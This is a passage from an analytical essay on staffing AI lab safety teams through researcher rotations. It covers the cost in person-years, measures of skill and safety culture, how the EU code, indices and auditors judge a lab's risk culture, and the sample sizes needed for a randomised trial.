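The lab gives up 60 person-years of capabilities research and gets 32.5 person-years of safety work, which is an inefficient way to staff safety teams. If 33 willing researchers moved into safety permanently, they would produce about as much safety work once they had learned the job, and the lab would lose little more than half as much capabilities research.

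Training takes up the other 27.5 person-years, which over 120 postings is about 12 weeks of staff time for each researcher trained. A lab considering a rotation should ask whether a safety course would be worth that much staff time, because the case for rotating researchers instead of hiring safety staff depends on what the researchers do after they return.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If learning takes three months instead of two, the net gain falls from 32.5 to 22.5 person-years. If a mentor can handle only two visitors, it falls to 25. If both are true, it falls to 15. Two weeks of overlap for each of 120 handovers would use up another four or five person-years.

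Some labs couldn't supply enough mentors. This example needs 15, each of whom would still spend half their time on their own work. In its survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, the Chinese company Z.ai reported "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center.

#### Five weeks every year

Some managers would prefer each researcher to rotate for just over five weeks every year. This takes the same 10% of her time and keeps each absence short. But if she needs two months to become useful, her first rotation will end before she has contributed anything.

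How much she gets done on later visits depends on how much she remembers. If she remembered everything and nothing changed while she was away, she would finish learning partway through her second visit, and over five years she would do as much useful work as on a single six-month posting. At an AI lab, though, many of the tests and tools will have changed. If she needed a month to catch up each time, she would have less than a week for useful work on each visit after the first.

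Averaged over five years, the 600 researchers would then produce about eight person-years of safety work a year, but mentoring would take up 7.5 of those. The lab would have 600 handovers a year instead of 120. Short annual visits make sense for emergency drills, which need little preparation, but not for developing tests.

### What to measure

Skill is the easiest thing to test. The lab could give a researcher a set of 50 records of a model at work before she leaves, when she returns and a year later. Ten records in each set would contain a serious fault that experts have already found. If the rotation works, she should catch more of the ten each time without flagging many of the harmless records. Mentors would soon learn to coach researchers on the faults in the test, so someone outside the programme should choose new faults for each round.

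A survey of safety climate should go to all 600 researchers and ask about recent events as well as opinions. Asking a researcher when she last saw a result she couldn't explain, and what she did about it, is more informative than asking whether her team takes safety seriously, because almost everyone will say it does. In a team of ten, people may fear that their manager will recognise their answers, so an outside firm should hold the replies and give managers only combined results for several teams.

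The number of problems staff report is useful but hard to interpret, since it can rise because staff have become more willing to speak up or because the models have got worse. The lab can separate the two by planting known faults, as it would to detect box-ticking. If it plants five in the logs each team reviews, it knows how many reports of them to expect. It should plant faults only in records, never in a live system.

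Decisions are closer to what the lab cares about. To see what each posting changed, the lab should compare the returning researcher's team with teams that have sent nobody, since every team changes some of its plans anyway. It should also ask the people who made the decisions whether they would have made the same ones without the returning researcher.

The colleagues who stayed behind can best judge whether a norm has spread. A returning researcher may believe she has changed her team when her colleagues only hear her out politely. The lab should ask them how the team handled its last odd result and how her absence affected their work. Some will resent having covered for her and rate the programme lower, which will help offset inflated ratings from participants.

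### How outsiders judge a lab's risk culture

Regulators and researchers outside the labs have started to assess labs' "risk culture", which is close to safety culture. A rotation would probably improve a lab's standing with them whether or not it worked, so how they assess labs affects how honestly a lab would run one.

#### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and its powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

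The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text that matters here. In Measure 8.3, companies promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the measure gives seven examples of what one looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
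- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

These signs are sensible, but they are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company need not show all seven. It could also produce several of them with little effort. If it surveys staff the week after a briefing on the framework, the results will show that they understand it. A manager who needs to show that people use the reporting channel can encourage 40 trivial reports and close them all promptly.

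A rotation could count against a lab on the third sign, because a visitor who is guaranteed a return to her old team is not very independent. Barring her from judging that team's model removes much of the problem. The code also affects who should run the programme. Under Measure 8.1, a company can presume that it has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. OpenAI's safety teams report to a research leader, so the company would need a different executive to monitor risk or another way to show that it complies. A lab should have the same independent executive run its rotation, because that person has less reason to let teams postpone it before every launch.

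#### Ratings of published promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On the criterion for risk culture, eight of the 12 scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills.

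Anthropic and xAI each scored 50% on the same criterion, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. By February 2026 xAI's safety team had left. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they warn that written commitments may not match practice. A lab could therefore raise its score by adding a paragraph about rotations to its framework, even if no researchers rotated.

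Two ratings of the same company can also differ widely. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its promises to protect staff who speak up, while the Future of Life Institute gave it 1.0 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy. The institute scored 29 separate items and gave a zero wherever it found no information. With that method, a lab is less likely to earn a high score from one good sentence, but a lab that keeps a sound policy private loses points.

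Under the same index's standard for culture, a company should have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The index gave all nine companies zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

A fixed threshold makes companies easy to compare, but at 70%, up to 180 of the 600 researchers might not feel able to raise a concern. If 20 of them worked on the testing team, where concerns matter most, readers couldn't tell from the average. A company could also reach the threshold by including sales staff, who rarely have a safety concern to raise.

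#### Auditors inside the company

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and more than 40 co-authors propose four levels of outside audit, each giving auditors more access than the one below.

| Level | What auditors learn about the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with company documents and interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
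| 2 | Months of interviews across several departments, comparing practice with written policy | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years of access, including internal messages about safety and a full assessment of safety culture | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

Only the third level includes a full assessment of culture. Brundage and colleagues thought that level might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They suggest auditors examine slow-moving matters such as culture once or twice a year. For now they recommend the second level for the most advanced companies. That level would be enough to check a rotation fairly well, because auditors could ask people on several teams what had changed. Even $1 million is small compared with the cost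 of 60 researchers for a year.

At the second level, however, auditors assume that what they sample is typical and that the company isn't trying to deceive them. A lab could send them to its best-run team, or let staff know which answers it wants. Auditors who want to be hired again also have a reason not to press too hard, so Brundage and colleagues want their pay not to depend on the company they audit.

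They also warn that it is easy to examine what is most visible instead of what is most dangerous. A rotation is very visible because it has a policy, a timetable and 120 completed postings a year. An auditor could spend a week reviewing these without learning whether anyone can stop a launch. She would do better to ask a dozen randomly chosen researchers who haven't rotated what happened the last time one of their colleagues raised a problem.

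### A trial in which teams start in random order

The lab can't send everyone at once, so some teams have to go first. If it chooses them at random, it gets an experiment for little extra money. If managers choose, the teams that already care about safety will probably volunteer to go early, and the rotation will look more effective than it is.

The lab would first pair similar teams, for instance by size and by how soon their model launches. A coin toss then decides which team in each pair starts early. During the first year, each of the 30 early teams sends four of its ten members, two at a time, which fills all 120 postings, while the late teams send nobody. After another six months with no one away, the lab repeats its survey and skill tests with all 600 researchers and compares the two groups. The late teams then begin their rotations.

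Anything else that happens in those 18 months, such as a new model or a public scandal, should affect both groups about equally. The lab must compare the groups as the coin toss assigned them, counting early teams that skipped the rotation as part of the early group. Otherwise the early group would lose its busiest teams while the other group kept them.

The comparison would still have flaws. Early teams will talk to late ones, which could make the rotation look weaker than it is. The early teams will also get more attention from executives, which could make it look stronger. And once the late teams start, the lab loses its comparison group, so the trial can't show whether a change in culture lasts for three years.

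#### How many people it needs

Suppose the main outcome is a climate score from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 0.7. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is then about 0.2 points, as if one person in five had moved up a full point. The number of people needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rotation has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The 2 accounts for chance affecting the average in both groups. Dividing by the square of the difference means that halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

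This formula treats everyone's answers as independent, but teammates share a manager and hear the same jokes about the testing team. Suppose the correlation between members of the same team is 0.1. The lab then has to multiply by a correction for teams of ten:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The trial now needs about 331 people in each group, or 662 altogether, so 600 researchers are slightly too few. A trial with 300 in each group is still worth running, because it would have about a 76% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32.

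The correlation is a guess, and it matters more than the missing 62 people. If it is 0.2, each group needs about 488 people. In Zohar's study, workers at the same factory largely agreed with one another, so a high correlation is quite possible for a climate survey.

Surveying everyone before the first posting would reduce the number of people the lab needs. If people's earlier answers account for a quarter of the variation in their later ones, the lab can adjust for them and needs roughly 250 people in each group instead of 331. With a 70% response rate, it would have 210 replies in each group and need about 209.

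A much bigger problem is that only four of the ten people in each early team will have done a posting. If those four each improve by half a standard deviation and nobody else changes, the team's average rises by 0.2 standard deviations. For the average to rise by 0.3, the six who stayed would have to improve by about 0.17 each. A survey of whole teams therefore tests mainly whether the norm spreads, and the lab could easily miss a real benefit to the people who went. The skill test is a better way to measure that benefit, since the effect on individuals could be large. For a fair comparison, the lab should draw lots in every team to decide who goes first, then compare the four who went from each early team with the first four in line in each late team.

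This was also the most intensive rotation the lab could manage. Under the ordinary schedule, only two people from each team would rotate each year. If each improved by half a standard deviation and nobody else improved, the average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations. A study would need about 3,000 people per group to detect that, more than any single lab could supply.

Before the first rotation begins, the lab should write down which results would make it expand, shrink or end the programme. Otherwise, an executive who has publicly announced the rotation will find something encouraging in almost any results. An internal audit department like the one Gomez and colleagues describe could keep the plan and check the analysis. The lab should also decide whether to test something cheaper instead, such as weekly feedback to managers on how often their teams discuss strange results. Testing both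 against doing nothing would take three groups and nearly 1,000 researchers.

#### Why the lab can't simply count disasters

A rotation is meant to prevent serious harm, but serious incidents are probably too rare for a lab to measure its effect on them. Suppose the lab normally has one serious incident a year, and a rotation halves the rate in the teams that take part. To detect that with 80% power, the lab would have to observe roughly 70 incidents, which would take more than 90 years. It would also be hard to tell which team had caused each incident, and a catastrophic one could end the trial.

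A few incident-free years would not prove that the rotation works. If a lab averages one incident a year, it has about a 37% chance of having none in any given year, even if the rotation has no effect.

Near misses are more common than serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The lab should investigate every near miss, but the number it hears about depends on how willing people are to report them. A rotation is partly meant to increase that willingness, so a successful programme could raise the count.

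The planted faults avoid this difficulty because the lab knows how many there are. Suppose teams that haven't rotated report 40% of them, and the lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. It would need about 94 faults in each group if the faults were independent, or about 132 if each team had five faults, again with a correlation of 0.1. A lab with 600 researchers has enough teams, since thirty teams in each group with five faults each would give 150.
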